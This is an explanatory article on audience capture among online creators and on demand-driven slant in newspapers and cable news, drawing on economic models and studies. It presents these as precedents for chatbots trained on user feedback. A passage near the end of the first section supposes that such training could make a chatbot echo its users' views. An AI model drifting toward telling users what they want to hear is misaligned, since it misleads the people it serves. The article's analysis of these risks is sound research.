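# Audience Capture and Demand-Driven Media Slant as Precedents for Chatbots Trained on User Feedback

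## What audience capture and demand-driven slant are

Audience capture is the drift of a creator's content or persona toward what the existing audience rewards. Commentators have used the phrase since about 2018, mostly for YouTubers, podcasters and newsletter writers. Economists who study the press use a related idea, demand-driven slant, in which a newspaper can lean politically because its readers lean that way and buy more copies when the coverage suits them. In both cases, the audience's money or attention affects what the supplier produces next. Companies that run AI chatbots now collect ratings and other reactions from their users and can train later versions on them, so a similar feedback loop could form.

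The usual example of a captured creator is Nicholas Perry, an American known online as Nikocado Avocado. He started a YouTube channel in 2014 with music and videos about vegan life, which few people watched. In September 2016 he announced that he was giving up veganism and criticized other vegans. That year he also took up mukbang, a format in which the host eats, often in large amounts, while talking to the camera. His first mukbang video drew 50,000 views within a couple of weeks. Gurwinder Bhogal's essay *The Perils of Audience Capture* describes how commenters then dared Perry to eat more and he set himself larger challenges, until he was eating a fast-food restaurant's entire menu in one sitting. Gizmodo's *Popular YouTuber Spent Two Years Secretly Uploading Pre-Recorded Videos* reports that he weighed 158 pounds before the change and 411 at his heaviest. By September 2024 his six channels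 had a total of 9.9 million subscribers.

A hypothetical daily newspaper serves a town where four in five voters back the same party. Its publisher has no strong politics and wants to sell papers and advertising. When the council cuts its budget, the editor can lead with the smaller tax bill or with the library that has to close. Over the years, she learns from sales, letters and cancellations which front page the town prefers. After a decade the paper clearly leans toward the majority party, although nobody told her to take a side.

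### The term and its two meanings

The phrase "audience capture" reached a wide readership in May 2018, when the journalist Bari Weiss wrote in the *New York Times* about the "intellectual dark web", a loose group of podcasters and speakers who felt shut out of established outlets and lived off their own audiences. Weiss listed "what Eric Weinstein has called 'audience capture'" among the risks of audience-supported work. Amor Mundi's *The Intellectual Dark Web* (2018), a digest from the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, reproduces the passage. Weiss did not claim that Weinstein, himself a member of the group, had invented the phrase. Singal (2021) similarly wrote in *On Tim Pool And Ideological Capture And Online Cruelty* that Weinstein introduced the term "at least in this context".

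In Weiss's account, the audience affects which subjects a podcaster chooses, so a podcaster could drift a long way without saying anything false. Stories about left-wing outrage did well with the group's fans, and she thought the members would find it hard to stop telling them. Her example of such a story was the $600,000 that the University of California, Berkeley, spent on security for a speech by the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro. Sam Harris, another member, told her that a few of the others had never said anything critical about Donald Trump.

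Bhogal made the idea popular in a much stronger form. He accepts that creators make business decisions about what sells, but he thinks they also undergo a "gradual and unwitting replacement of a person's identity". His argument starts from the sociologist Charles Cooley's "looking-glass self", the theory that people form a sense of who they are by imagining how others see them. This works tolerably well among friends and family, because they know the person and mostly wish them well. But an online audience consists of strangers, whom the creator knows only through what some of them post. These strangers give most attention to outlandish behaviour, so the creator exaggerates it, and the exaggeration becomes a brand. Eventually any departure from the brand feels false to both the audience and the creator.

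Bhogal's evidence for this is indirect. He cites the spotlight effect (people imagine that others are watching them), the watching-eye effect (people behave differently near a picture of eyes) and the Proteus effect (people in virtual spaces take on the traits they associate with their avatars). None of these findings comes from following creators over the several years in which the replacement is supposed to happen. He also calls audience capture "an irresistible force" but says he has mostly resisted it by posting on so many subjects that only open-minded people would care to follow him. If that worked, creators have some control over who their audience is, and the force is weaker than he claims.

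Later events in Perry's life tell against the strong version. Bhogal, writing before they happened, thought that salvation seemed out of Perry's reach. On 6 September 2024, Perry posted a video revealing that he had lost more than 250 pounds over two years and had hidden it by uploading videos he had recorded earlier. "I was in total control the entire time," he wrote in an email quoted in Deccan Herald's *Why a YouTuber's drastic weight loss went viral*. A performer has obvious reasons to say this afterwards, but Perry had told an interviewer in 2021, well before the reveal, that his videos were "all completely scripted". For two years he also looked visibly different from the character in his uploads, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the character had replaced him.

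But while Perry was losing weight, his subscribers still received the character they had subscribed to, and in the reveal he ate a large tray of noodles and said he would carry on with mukbang for now. The definition at the start of this section therefore refers to content or persona, which anyone can observe, and leaves open what happens to the creator's sense of self.

Perry's first and largest change, from violin to food, does not fit the definition well either. Hardly anyone was watching his violin videos, so there was almost no existing audience to capture him, and he found a new one by trying something else. Only his later escalation, from eating on camera to eating entire menus, looks like a creator following his existing audience.

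It is also unclear who was rewarding Perry. Bhogal blames the viewers and their dares, while Gizmodo relates the popular version in which Perry lost his way "chasing the algorithm", meaning YouTube's recommendation system. These are different sources of reward, because a platform decides how much attention each creator gets and has its own reasons for those decisions. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models creators who value both attention and money, with diminishing returns, and weigh them against the effort of making things. The platform in the model can reward them with either. Even when it can pay cash, as YouTube and TikTok do through their creator programmes, it can still profit by distorting its recommendations to steer extra attention to creators, and under mild conditions it does best to reserve cash for the most able. So a creator who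 responds to view counts may be following the platform's commercial interest as well as the audience's taste, whereas a newspaper editor who gets cancellation letters hears from her readers more directly.

### Slant, and slant that readers ask for

Slant is a systematic tilt in what a source reports or says, measured against a benchmark such as the country's other daily papers or the language of one party's politicians. The choice of benchmark can change the result. A single lopsided article is not slant, since any paper produces some of those in both directions. Slant also does not require falsehood. If one editor always leads with the tax bill and another always leads with the library, both may print only accurate sentences, but their papers will still differ in a regular way that a reader could predict from knowing each paper's town.

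Demand-driven slant is slant that a supplier adopts because its audience prefers it. Slant can also come from the supply side, through an owner's convictions or a newsroom whose members mostly vote the same way. The two kinds may produce identical front pages, but they respond differently to change. If the owner sells the paper to someone of the opposite party, demand-driven slant should stay about the same because the readers are the same, while slant that came from the owner should change.

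Audience capture, in Weiss's modest sense, is close to demand-driven slant in a one-person business. One difference is that audience capture is a drift over time, whereas a newspaper may have been slanted toward its readers from its first issue. Another is that a podcaster who works alone has no owner or newsroom to counter the audience's influence.

### Four processes behind one picture

Everyday talk about capture runs together four processes.

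People tend to choose sources whose views are close to their own, and to enjoy those sources more. This audience preference can affect which sources people choose even if no source changes what it publishes.

The supplier, such as an editor or a creator, sees what brings in sales, views or praise and produces more of it. This is adaptation, which here means changing output in response to reward, whether or not the person is aware of the change.

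Dissatisfied readers and followers leave, and the supplier's rewards then come from those who remain. Suppose that majority-party readers rate a newspaper's coverage 8 out of 10 and minority-party readers rate it 3. With four majority readers to every minority reader, the average rating is 7. If enough minority readers cancel to make the ratio nine to one, the average rises to 7.5 through a composition effect, although no one likes the newspaper any better than before.

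Readers can also be persuaded by what they read, and people who read one newspaper for years may come to share its views.

All four can produce the same observed result, as an example from the invented town shows. The daily starts with 2,250 subscribers, of whom 1,800, or 80 per cent, back the majority party. Ten years later its coverage leans further toward that party, and 90 per cent of its subscribers back it. Each row below shows a different way this could have happened.

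| What happened | Subscribers afterwards | Of whom back the majority party |
|---|---|---|
| Taste for agreement: the owner tilts the paper to please himself, and 2,250 households that like the new tone subscribe | 4,500 | 4,050 (90%) |
| Adaptation: 225 subscribers switch party for reasons of their own, and the editor follows them | 2,250 | 2,025 (90%) |
| Departure: the owner tilts the paper, and 250 minority-party subscribers cancel | 2,000 | 1,800 (90%) |
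| Persuasion: the owner tilts the paper, and 225 subscribers come round to his view | 2,250 | 2,025 (90%) |

Readers captured the paper only in the adaptation row. In the other three, the owner changed the paper's slant first, for his own reasons, and the readership changed afterwards. Scoring the front pages and polling the subscribers at both dates would give the same result in every row, so those measurements alone could make all four look like audience capture. Circulation figures help with two of the rows, because a paper that doubles its sales has not been driving people away. They can't separate adaptation from persuasion, because the totals in those two rows are identical. To do that, an investigator has to know whether the paper or its readers changed first, or find something that shifted one and could not have affected the other.

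Several of these processes usually occur at once in real papers and channels, and each can reinforce the others. For example, a small adaptation drives a few people away, the remaining audience approves more warmly, and the editor takes that approval as encouragement. The processes are still worth distinguishing because they do different damage. Persuasion changes a town's opinions, while departure may change nobody's mind but leave the minority without a local paper.

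The same four questions apply to chatbots. Developers collect user feedback, including ratings, choices between two answers, and whether someone came back the next day, and can use it in further training. Do users prefer answers that agree with them? Does training on their reactions move the chatbot in that direction? Do users who dislike the result leave, so that later feedback comes from those who like it? Does the chatbot change the views of the users who stay? A chatbot that came to sound more and more like its users would be consistent with a yes to any of these questions.

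### What the famous cases cannot show

Almost everything written about audience capture relies on a few striking individuals. Besides Perry, Bhogal discusses two political commentators. Louise Mensch, a former Conservative politician in Britain, won a large following with a 2016 story on Trump and Russia and then, he says, turned to increasingly speculative theories. Maajid Nawaz, who had founded a counter-terrorism think tank, took up theories about the pandemic and a New World Order. Singal's example is Tim Pool, who made his name livestreaming the Occupy Wall Street protests and, in Singal's telling, later filled a very successful YouTube show with conspiracy theories. Neuroscience Of's *The Psychology and Economics of Audience Capture* opens with Perry again, and several articles about him still count as one case.

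These writers noticed people who had changed dramatically and then looked to their audiences for the reason, but other explanations fit the same facts. Nawaz lost his radio show, told his followers that his newsletter was now his family's only income, and went on to write about wilder theories. Bhogal thinks Nawaz was living up to his subscribers' expectations, but Nawaz may have already changed his mind and kept the followers who agreed with him.

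The cases also don't show how often audience capture happens. Bhogal thinks that "every influencer" has probably felt the effect to some degree, but he gives no figures. Suppose there are a million creators with a real following. If one in ten thousand drifted the way Perry did, there would be a hundred such stories, more than enough for every essay on the subject. If half of them drifted, the essays would probably still feature the same few names, since writers pick the most vivid cases. Settling the question would require looking at the creators nobody writes about, including those who were offered the same rewards and didn't change.

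Less dramatic cases look different. In *On Audience Capture* (2022), the writer of a small newsletter, the Weekly Thing, explains that he turned off his email service's report of which links readers clicked most. He was sure that seeing it would influence what he wrote about, and he doubted that he could ever prove otherwise. Other creators want more information about their audience. *Proxona* (2024), which presents a tool that lets creators question simulated audience members, began with a study of 13 creators. They struggled to work out why viewers watched or stopped watching, wanted more direct feedback than likes and comments, and often felt unsure how to adapt to what the audience expected. Thirteen people are too few to establish a rate either. But a creator who cannot tell what the audience wants is less likely to be captured by it, and such cases do not get written up as cautionary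 tales.

Newspapers are easier to study in bulk because there are hundreds of them, each with a home market whose election results are public. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used those results to estimate how much of the slant in American dailies comes from readers and how much from owners.

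## Why a newspaper that wants readers slants toward them

Gentzkow and Shapiro's estimate makes sense only if a publisher interested just in sales has a reason to slant its coverage. That reason needs explaining, because if people buy a newspaper to find out what happened, a rival with straighter coverage should take a slanted paper's customers. Economists have two well-known explanations. In one, readers enjoy news that agrees with them and will accept some slant to get it. In the other, readers want only the truth but can't check most stories, so they judge a newspaper partly by whether its reports sound plausible to them.

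### Readers who enjoy agreement

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) treats slant as a choice of which details to print. Suppose unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 per cent. One newspaper can run the headline "Recession Fears Grow", give the new rate and the 200,000 extra people out of work, and quote a Harvard economist who blames the government. Another can run "Turnaround in Sight", describe a rise of just 0.2 points, and quote a stock-market strategist who thinks it is a good time to invest. Neither story contains a false statement, but the first omits the old rate and the second omits both rates.

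To work out how far an editor should go, Mullainathan and Shleifer place facts, news and beliefs on one number line. Let d be what the reporters find out, s the slant the editor adds, n = d + s the news as printed, and b what the reader already believes. A reader who buys the newspaper at price P gets

U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here ū is the value of reading the news at all. The term χs² is the effort a reader spends digging the facts out of a slanted story, and φ(n − b)² is the discomfort of reading something far from what one believes. χ (chi) and φ (phi) set how much each of these matters. If φ is zero, the reader cares only about accuracy and price.

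The publisher chooses a slanting policy and a price before any particular story breaks. Readers know from experience how much pleasure the newspaper usually gives them, and they buy on that basis, so nobody is deceived about the policy. A publisher without rivals can raise the price until readers are only just willing to pay it, which means that she earns most by pleasing them most. If all her readers hold the same belief, she needs the s that makes the two costs smallest for each d. Setting the derivative to zero gives χs + φ(d + s − b) = 0, and therefore

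s = φ/(χ + φ) × (b − d)

So the editor moves the news a fixed fraction of the way from the facts to the readers' belief, and this fraction is larger when readers care more about having the news agree with them.

Suppose all the readers in the invented town expect a good year for the council's finances, +6 on a scale where 0 is an ordinary year, but the accounts come in at −2. Readers mind slant three times as much as disagreement, so χ is 3 and φ is 1. The formula gives a slant of ¼ × 8 = 2, and the newspaper reports an ordinary year. Honest reporting would cause each reader 64 units of discomfort (8 squared). Telling readers exactly what they expected would take a slant of 8 and cause 192. A slant of 2 causes 48, with 12 from the slant and 36 from the remaining disagreement, while a slant of 1 or 3 would cause 52. If readers minded disagreement as much as slant, the best slant would double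 to 4.

The same formula fits partisans badly in one respect. Had the accounts come in at +10, the newspaper would have reported 9, because the news was better than readers expected, but a loyal supporter of the party in power would presumably enjoy that surprise. Even readers who expect an ordinary year get slanted news, with the editor softening −2 to −1.5, because they don't want to change their minds either. Strictly, the formula describes people who dislike revising a belief, which overlaps with political loyalty but is a different thing.

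If a second publisher arrives and everyone in town still holds the same belief, both newspapers settle on the slant that a single publisher would have chosen, because readers would all leave a paper whose slant they liked less. With identical products, the two can compete only on price, and they cut it to zero because the model assumes that printing costs nothing. Readers pay less for news that is just as slanted. Mullainathan and Shleifer think this could apply to foreign affairs or crime, where most of a country's readers may share a view. In an interview for a newspaper column, *another view of news bias as selling point*, Mullainathan said that talk of bias had grown over the previous 20 years along with competition.

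### When readers disagree

People in most towns hold different opinions. Mullainathan and Shleifer consider a case where readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and both weights, χ and φ, are 1. A single publisher then slants toward 0, the middle belief. She prints half of what the reporters found, so both good and bad news look milder than they were. To sell to everyone, she can't charge more than the readers at the two ends will pay, and slanting toward one end would lose the readers at the other. In general, the highest price she can charge everyone is ū − χφ/(χ + φ) × v − φb₂², where v is the variance of the facts and b₂ is the most extreme belief. If opinions are too far apart, she stops serving the readers at the ends and charges the rest more.

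Two competing publishers behave very differently. One slants as if her readers believed −1.5 and the other as if his believed 1.5, although nobody in town holds a belief beyond −1 or 1. In general, each slants toward one and a half times the nearest extreme belief and charges 6φ²/(χ + φ) × b₂². The table compares the two situations and also assumes that ū is 6.5 and the variance of the facts is 1. The last row is Mullainathan and Shleifer's measure of bias, the average squared gap between the news people read and the facts.

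| | One newspaper | Two newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief the editor slants toward | 0 | −1.5 and 1.5 |
| News printed when the facts are 0 | 0 | −0.75 and 0.75 |
| Price | 5 | 3 |
| Average squared slant | 0.25 | 0.81 |

Competition has cut the price by two-fifths and more than tripled the bias. Apart from the price, the three-quarters of readers with beliefs between −0.75 and 0.75 preferred the old newspaper. But they all pay 2 less, and by the utility formula every reader is better off overall.

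The publishers slant their newspapers beyond their own readers' views because they can charge more when the newspapers are far apart. Readers in the middle are the most likely to switch. When the two newspapers are similar, a small price cut wins over many of these readers, so both publishers have to keep prices low. When the newspapers are far apart, the same cut wins over few. Suppose the newspapers are at −1 and 1, and each charges 2 and has 50 of the town's 100 readers, for an income of 100. If the left-hand newspaper moves out to −1.1, then once both have adjusted their prices it charges about 2.07, keeps 49 readers and takes in about 101.5. Moving outward stops raising income once the newspapers reach −1.5 and 1.5, where each takes in 150 and would lose a little by moving 0.1 in either direction.

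This overshooting depends on readers paying for news. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, survey the theoretical work and build a simpler model in which news is free and advertisers pay for each reader. If there are two camps of readers who like confirmation enough, two newspapers give each camp the slant it likes best and go no further. They also describe a model by Chan and Suen in which news is free, opinions vary continuously, and both newspapers choose the same slant. Mullainathan and Shleifer say that their own results depend on price competition. The prediction that newspapers cater to readers is therefore more robust than the prediction that they slant further than readers like. Mullainathan and Shleifer also warn that more Western news in the Arab world might push the broadcaster Al Jazeera toward more extreme coverage. That requires broadcasters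 to divide the audience, which happens in only some of these models.

Opposite slants do help people who read more than one newspaper. Suppose a story consists of a list of facts, some good for the government and some bad, and editors slant it by leaving facts out. If one newspaper drops the good facts and another drops the bad ones, someone who reads both gets the whole list. But if everyone in town agrees, both editors drop the same facts, and the second newspaper adds nothing. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences of opinion among readers matter more for accuracy than competition does. They give the example of the Monica Lewinsky affair, in which partisans in the press on both sides dug up the details that suited them, and most of the truth came out.

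But the person who benefits in this way is a hypothetical "conscientious reader" who reads all the news and is too rare to affect what editors print. Everyone else in the model buys one newspaper. Cross-checking also works less well when the rival newspaper may not print an item that one editor drops.

### Readers who want only the truth

In 2003, American troops fought a battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News reported that they had killed at least 54 Iraqis while fending off ambushes. The *New York Times* reported that as many as 54 insurgents had been killed and added that Iraqis disputed the figure. Al Jazeera's English website said the only corpses at the local hospital were those of civilians. Gentzkow and Shapiro use this example, and their explanation doesn't assume that audiences enjoy having their views confirmed. An American viewer who already trusts the army's account and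 an Arab viewer who already doubts it may both want the most reliable source, but each has reason to find a different report more believable.

In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005 working paper, published in a journal in 2006), Gentzkow and Shapiro reason that a news organization wants a reputation for accuracy, but its audience has to infer its quality from the reports themselves. When a report contradicts something the audience has good reason to believe, the audience may take it as a sign of a poor source, because poor sources make more mistakes.

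A small example with invented figures shows how this can hurt an honest newspaper. Readers in many towns think there is a 70 per cent chance that a tax cut helped local business, and it did help in 70 per cent of the towns. Half of the 200 newspapers are well informed and always find out whether the tax cut helped. The other half are poorly informed and get it right 80 per cent of the time. Readers can't tell which kind they have, and for now every newspaper prints what it finds.

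- Of the well-informed newspapers, 70 report that the tax cut helped and 30 that it hurt.
- Of the poorly informed ones, 62 report that it helped (56 correctly and 6 by mistake) and 38 that it hurt (24 correctly and 14 by mistake).

Readers can work out that 70 of the 132 newspapers printing "helped" are well informed, or 53 per cent, compared with 30 of the 68 printing "hurt", or 44 per cent. Each newspaper started with a 50 per cent chance of being well informed, so those whose report matched readers' beliefs gained credibility and the others lost it, although all of them were honest. The readers took no pleasure in agreement, and they made no error, because reports that contradict a well-founded belief are wrong more often.

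An editor at a poorly informed newspaper who finds that the tax cut hurt business now has a reason to print the opposite. Suppose that editors do this with 8 of the 38 unwelcome findings. The poorly informed newspapers then report "helped" 70 times and "hurt" 30 times, as the well-informed ones do, so after either report readers still see a 50 per cent chance that a newspaper is well informed. The temptation then disappears, because readers who expect some editors to bury bad news give more credit to those who print it. But readers have lost information, since an unwelcome finding was right 63 per cent of the time. They will value the news less, and the editors who buried their findings are back at the 50 per cent they began with. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model too, slant can arise even though it leaves everyone worse off.

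Editors can't escape the pressure to slant by promising to be honest, because readers couldn't check the promise. The publisher in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model doesn't have this problem. She announces her slanting policy in advance, and readers buy the newspaper because they like the policy.

Experiments suggest that people judge sources in roughly this way. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) cites two by Thaler. In the first, people thought news that suited their politics was more likely to come from a truthful source. In the second, senders with an incentive to appear truthful tailored false reports to what the receivers wanted to believe. However, Thaler describes the receivers' beliefs as politically motivated, so these people may not have been weighing evidence like the readers in the example. Some may have trusted a source because they liked its message,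 in which case the results would reflect both theories.

Hörner and Onuchic also show that pressure to sound plausible need not lead to moderate claims. In their model, a person chooses between two sources, one that knows the truth and one that knows nothing, each wanting only to be chosen. She has some rough knowledge and can reject claims that fall too far from it. If she picks at random when both claims seem possible, the uninformed source does best with moderate claims, which she is least likely to reject. If she instead favors the more surprising claim, that advantage disappears. The informed source can then do no better than tell the truth, and the uninformed source's claims vary as widely as the truth does.

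In one example, claims lie on a scale from −1 to 1, and the person choosing between two of them has rough knowledge that can be off by up to 0.6. One rule that works is for her to choose the most extreme claim of all with 80 per cent probability when both claims seem possible. She loses nothing by following this rule, since she has no better way to choose. But nothing makes her follow it, and the same model has other stable outcomes, including one in which neither source conveys any information. She also knows that exactly one of the two sources is informed, which a newspaper reader rarely knows. Hörner and Onuchic mainly have in mind people who compare two chatbot answers, with news media as a second case.

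### Rivals and later verification

The tax-cut example changes if readers eventually learn what happened. When a report turns out to be right, readers put the chance that the newspaper is well informed at 56 per cent (100 of the 180 that would have been right). When it turns out to be wrong, they put it at zero. If an editor at a poorly informed newspaper has an unwelcome finding, it is right 63 per cent of the time. If readers are certain to learn the truth, printing the finding gives her an average credibility of 35 per cent and printing the opposite gives her 20, so she prints what she found.

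Editors stop burying unwelcome findings well before readers are certain to learn the truth. If readers never learn it, editors bury 21 per cent of these findings. If readers learn it one time in five, editors bury about 11 per cent, and they bury none once the chance reaches a little under two in five. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise predict that slant is generally milder where the audience gets independent evidence about what happened. It should therefore be weaker in reports about the weather or a coming election result, which people soon see for themselves, than in reports about whether a distant war is going well.

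Rival newspapers also help, because each gives readers another way to find out the truth. If each independent rival reveals the truth one time in five, one rival leaves the 11 per cent just described, two cut it to about 1 per cent, and three eliminate it. The rivals have to be independent, because two newspapers with one owner have little reason to expose each other. Gentzkow and Shapiro's prediction is specifically about outlets with separate owners.

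In Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory, more competition leaves slant unchanged when readers agree and can increase it when they don't. Later verification has no direct effect on slant, because the formula for readers' utility has no term for finding out afterwards that the news was slanted. It could matter indirectly, by changing what readers believe or making them less tolerant of slant. But much of the slant they describe could go undetected however carefully readers check for errors. Readers of "Turnaround in Sight" may later learn the full unemployment figures and still find no false sentence in the story. Gentzkow and colleagues distinguish misreporting from the selection of true facts. They know of no systematic evidence on which is more common, though they think selection plays a large role. If so, verification reveals only part of the slant, even where readers care only about the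 truth.

Competition can eliminate slant that comes from owners. In Gentzkow and colleagues' model, two owners each want to sway the public, but their readers want accurate news. If one slants, the other can slant a little less and take the whole audience, so neither slants at all. This holds even if the owners share the same politics. The argument depends on readers wanting accuracy, so it fails when they prefer news that agrees with them.

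Gentzkow and colleagues also describe a third reason to prefer a like-minded source, which they call delegation. Suppose a supporter of the mayor would vote against him only over serious misconduct, and she doesn't have time to read a 300-page inquiry. A newspaper friendly to the mayor will call for his resignation only if the evidence is strong, so its judgment helps her decide how to vote. A hostile newspaper would call for his resignation over much less. She therefore buys the newspaper that usually agrees with her, even though she takes no pleasure in agreement and doesn't misjudge the newspaper's quality. Delegation explains slant in what newspapers select and summarize, but it gives them no reason to misreport, because a false report is less useful to her.

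The three kinds of reader would respond differently to a newspaper that often contradicted them but had an excellent, well-documented record of accuracy. Readers with a strong taste for agreement wouldn't buy it. Readers who had been judging quality by plausibility would now have better evidence and might switch to it. The mayor's supporter would consider how much misconduct it took for the newspaper to turn against the mayor. Without such a newspaper, all three buy the one that leans their way, and a publisher who watches only her sales can't tell them apart. All three explanations therefore predict a close match between a town's politics and its newspaper's slant, so such a match can't show which kind of reader the publisher has.

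## How much of newspaper slant readers explain

In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro measured how closely American newspapers match the politics of the places where they sell. They scored 433 dailies for slant and estimated which slant would have sold best in each market. Readers' preferences accounted for roughly 20 per cent of the variation in measured slant, and the owner's identity accounted for far less.

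### Scoring newspapers by the language of Congress

In 2005, Republicans in Congress tended to call the federal tax on inheritances the "death tax", while Democrats called it the "estate tax". When President Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions, Republicans spoke of "personal accounts" and Democrats of "private accounts". Reporters also have to choose between such names, and Gentzkow and Shapiro used these choices to place each newspaper on a scale between the two parties.

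Gentzkow and Shapiro started with the two-word and three-word phrases in the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates. For each phrase, they computed a chi-squared statistic, which is high when one party uses the phrase often and much more than the other party does. If both parties speak about the same amount, a phrase that Republicans use 300 times and Democrats 30 times scores ten times as high as one they use 30 times and 3 times, because small counts are more likely to be lopsided by chance. They dropped phrases that appeared very rarely or very often in newspapers, and kept the 500 highest-scoring phrases of each length.

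The advantage of this procedure is that the researchers don't decide which phrases are partisan, but it picks up some phrases for accidental reasons. It classified "natural gas" as Republican and "Rosa Parks" as Democratic, although a newspaper that used either phrase often may just have been covering a local industry or Parks's death that year.

The next step was to turn the phrases into a score. For every phrase p, Gentzkow and Shapiro fitted a straight line relating how often members of Congress used it to how their constituencies had voted in the 2004 presidential election. The line has an intercept a and a slope b. If f is how often a newspaper uses the phrase, as a share of its uses of all 1,000 phrases, then

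slant = Σ bₚ(fₚ − aₚ) / Σ bₚ²

Suppose the formula used only two phrases, "death tax" and "estate tax". Members from constituencies that voted 40 per cent Republican say "death tax" 4 times in every thousand uses of the chosen phrases, and members from 60 per cent constituencies say it 6 times. For "estate tax", the numbers are 6 and 4. A newspaper that prints "death tax" 4.5 times per thousand matches a member from a 45 per cent constituency on that phrase. If it prints "estate tax" 5 times per thousand, it matches a member from a 50 per cent constituency. The formula gives 47.5, the average of the two, because the slopes are equally steep. When the slopes differ, the formula gives more weight to the phrases that best separate the parties.

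Gentzkow and Shapiro checked their scores against ratings of newspapers by users of Mondo Times, a media directory, and found a correlation of about 0.4. The scores capture only the choice of words. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), who scored television channels in a similar way in *Bias in Cable News*, pointed out that the method can't detect when a host plays an opponent's speech to mock it. It also misses much of the slant that comes from leaving facts out, since a newspaper can do that without using partisan phrases.

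### Finding the slant that sells best

Researchers can measure readers' taste by comparing a newspaper's sales across neighbourhoods in a single metropolitan area. Everyone there can buy the same newspaper, so differences in sales must come from differences between the neighbourhoods. Gentzkow and Shapiro had circulation figures by ZIP code for 290 newspapers. Officials don't report votes by ZIP code, so the researchers measured each area's politics by the share of its residents' political donations that went to Republicans.

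Republican areas may buy more newspapers for reasons unrelated to slant, such as age or income, but comparing newspapers can allow for this. Suppose a right-leaning newspaper sells to 40 per cent of households in its city's Republican areas and 35 per cent in the Democratic areas, while a left-leaning newspaper in another city sells to 32 and 36 per cent. If the only difference were that Republicans read more, both newspapers would sell better in Republican areas. Instead, the right-leaning newspaper sells 5 points better there and the left-leaning one 4 points worse, and the 9-point difference reflects readers' taste for slant. In the real data, newspapers with more Republican language sold relatively better in Republican areas.

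Gentzkow and Shapiro used these estimates to calculate the slant that would have earned each newspaper the most. As in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a reader's dissatisfaction grows with the square of a distance, here between the newspaper's slant and the reader's preferred slant. The best-selling slant is therefore a kind of average of what people in the market want, and it moves right as the market becomes more Republican.

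On average, the newspapers' actual slants were close to these profit-maximizing slants. This match wasn't guaranteed, because the calculation depends on what readers buy in different neighbourhoods, while the actual slant depends on what editors print. It is also evidence against the complaint that liberal journalists keep American newspapers well to the left of what their readers want, at least for the word choices that the score measures.

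Newspapers could also match the politics of their markets because they persuade their readers. To address this, Gentzkow and Shapiro used church attendance, measured in surveys going back to the 1970s. Regular churchgoers vote Republican more often, and a newspaper's political wording is unlikely to affect whether people go to church. When they used only the part of the local vote that church attendance predicts, newspapers' slant still followed local politics about as strongly.

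This argument would fail if churchgoing affected newspapers through something other than what readers want. For example, a religious town may supply religious reporters, who write differently without thinking about sales. But if churchgoers like different language regardless of how they vote, the result still reflects what readers want. The test makes persuasion an unlikely explanation for most of the match, but newspapers may still persuade some readers.

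Gentzkow and Shapiro used newspaper chains to separate the influence of owners from that of readers, because one chain may own papers in both Republican and Democratic towns. If owners set the slant, a chain's papers should have a similar slant wherever they sell. Papers in the same chain do have a similar slant, but chains tend to buy papers near one another, where readers are also alike. After Gentzkow and Shapiro controlled for location and local politics, two papers with the same owner were hardly more similar than two with different owners. Owners' political donations didn't help predict slant either.

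### The other 80 per cent

Most of the variation remains unexplained, and some of it is probably not slant. Many newspapers print a given phrase only a few times a year, so their scores depend partly on chance. A newspaper near the Mexican border may print "illegal immigration" often because immigration is local news. If half of the measured variation came from these sources, readers' preferences would account for 40 per cent of the real differences in slant between newspapers.

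The rest could come from editors who misjudge their readers, reporters' views, a newspaper's decades-old habits, or owners whose influence varies across their newspapers. So the 80 per cent can't be read as the share of slant that journalists and owners are responsible for.

The 20 per cent figure depends on how much readers differ between markets as well as on how strongly newspapers respond to them, so it does not show that the response is weak. *Media Slant is Contagious* (Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2010 study's estimate that a Republican vote 10 percentage points higher is associated with a slant 0.375 standard deviations further right. If the Republican vote varies between markets with a standard deviation of 12 points, this response accounts for about 20 per cent of the variation in slant. If the standard deviation were 6 points, the same response would account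 for only 5 per cent.

The percentage also excludes anything all newspapers share. If every daily played down the same foreign scandal because readers everywhere disliked hearing about it, their coverage of it would not differ, and readers' taste would explain none of the variation.

The small figure for owners has a similar limitation. If one newspaper in 20 had an owner who moved it a standard deviation to the right, and the other 19 owners had no effect, owners would account for less than 5 per cent of the variation across the industry, even though that newspaper's readers would see a large change.

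### Owners who depart from their audience

Evidence from television shows that the slant of some outlets differs from the slant that would attract the most viewers. Martin and Yurukoglu wanted to measure how much viewers like agreeable news and how far it changes their votes. These are hard to separate because conservatives choose to watch Fox News. But in the 1990s, cable companies often gave new channels whatever number was free, so Fox might be channel 25 in one town and channel 65 in the next. Channels with lower numbers get more viewers.

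Where Fox News's channel number was one standard deviation lower, people watched about 2.5 more minutes of it a week. Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that this raised the Republican vote by 0.3 percentage points among the people who watched more because of the channel number. The number did not predict how places had voted in 1996, before most of them could watch Fox News, so it is unlikely that cable companies had given the channel lower numbers in Republican towns.

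They then built a model in which people choose channels partly for their politics and gradually move toward the politics of what they watch. Viewers preferred channels that shared their views. In 2008, a viewer whose politics matched Fox's was about 45 per cent more likely to watch Fox than the more liberal MSNBC. But Fox was much more conservative than it would have been if it had chosen its slant to attract the largest audience. Its actual slant was close to the one that would have given it the most influence over elections.

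MSNBC seems to have followed a more commercial path. For its first ten years it had hosts from across the political spectrum, and in the early 2000s its language was close to CNN's. Around 2006 it changed its business strategy, and its language moved left. Before 2004, its audience and Fox's had been very similar. By 2008, in the model's simulation, about 60 per cent of MSNBC's audience voted Democratic and about three-quarters of Fox's voted Republican.

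The estimate that a more centrist Fox would have drawn more viewers depends on a model's assumptions about how viewers react to slants that Fox never tried. Channels also earn money from the fees cable companies pay to carry them, and those companies may pay more for a channel whose viewers would cancel their subscriptions without it than for one with a larger but less attached audience. Fox could therefore have had a commercial reason to be further right than the position that would maximize its viewership. The result is good evidence that Fox did not simply maximize its audience, but weaker evidence that its owner's politics were the reason.

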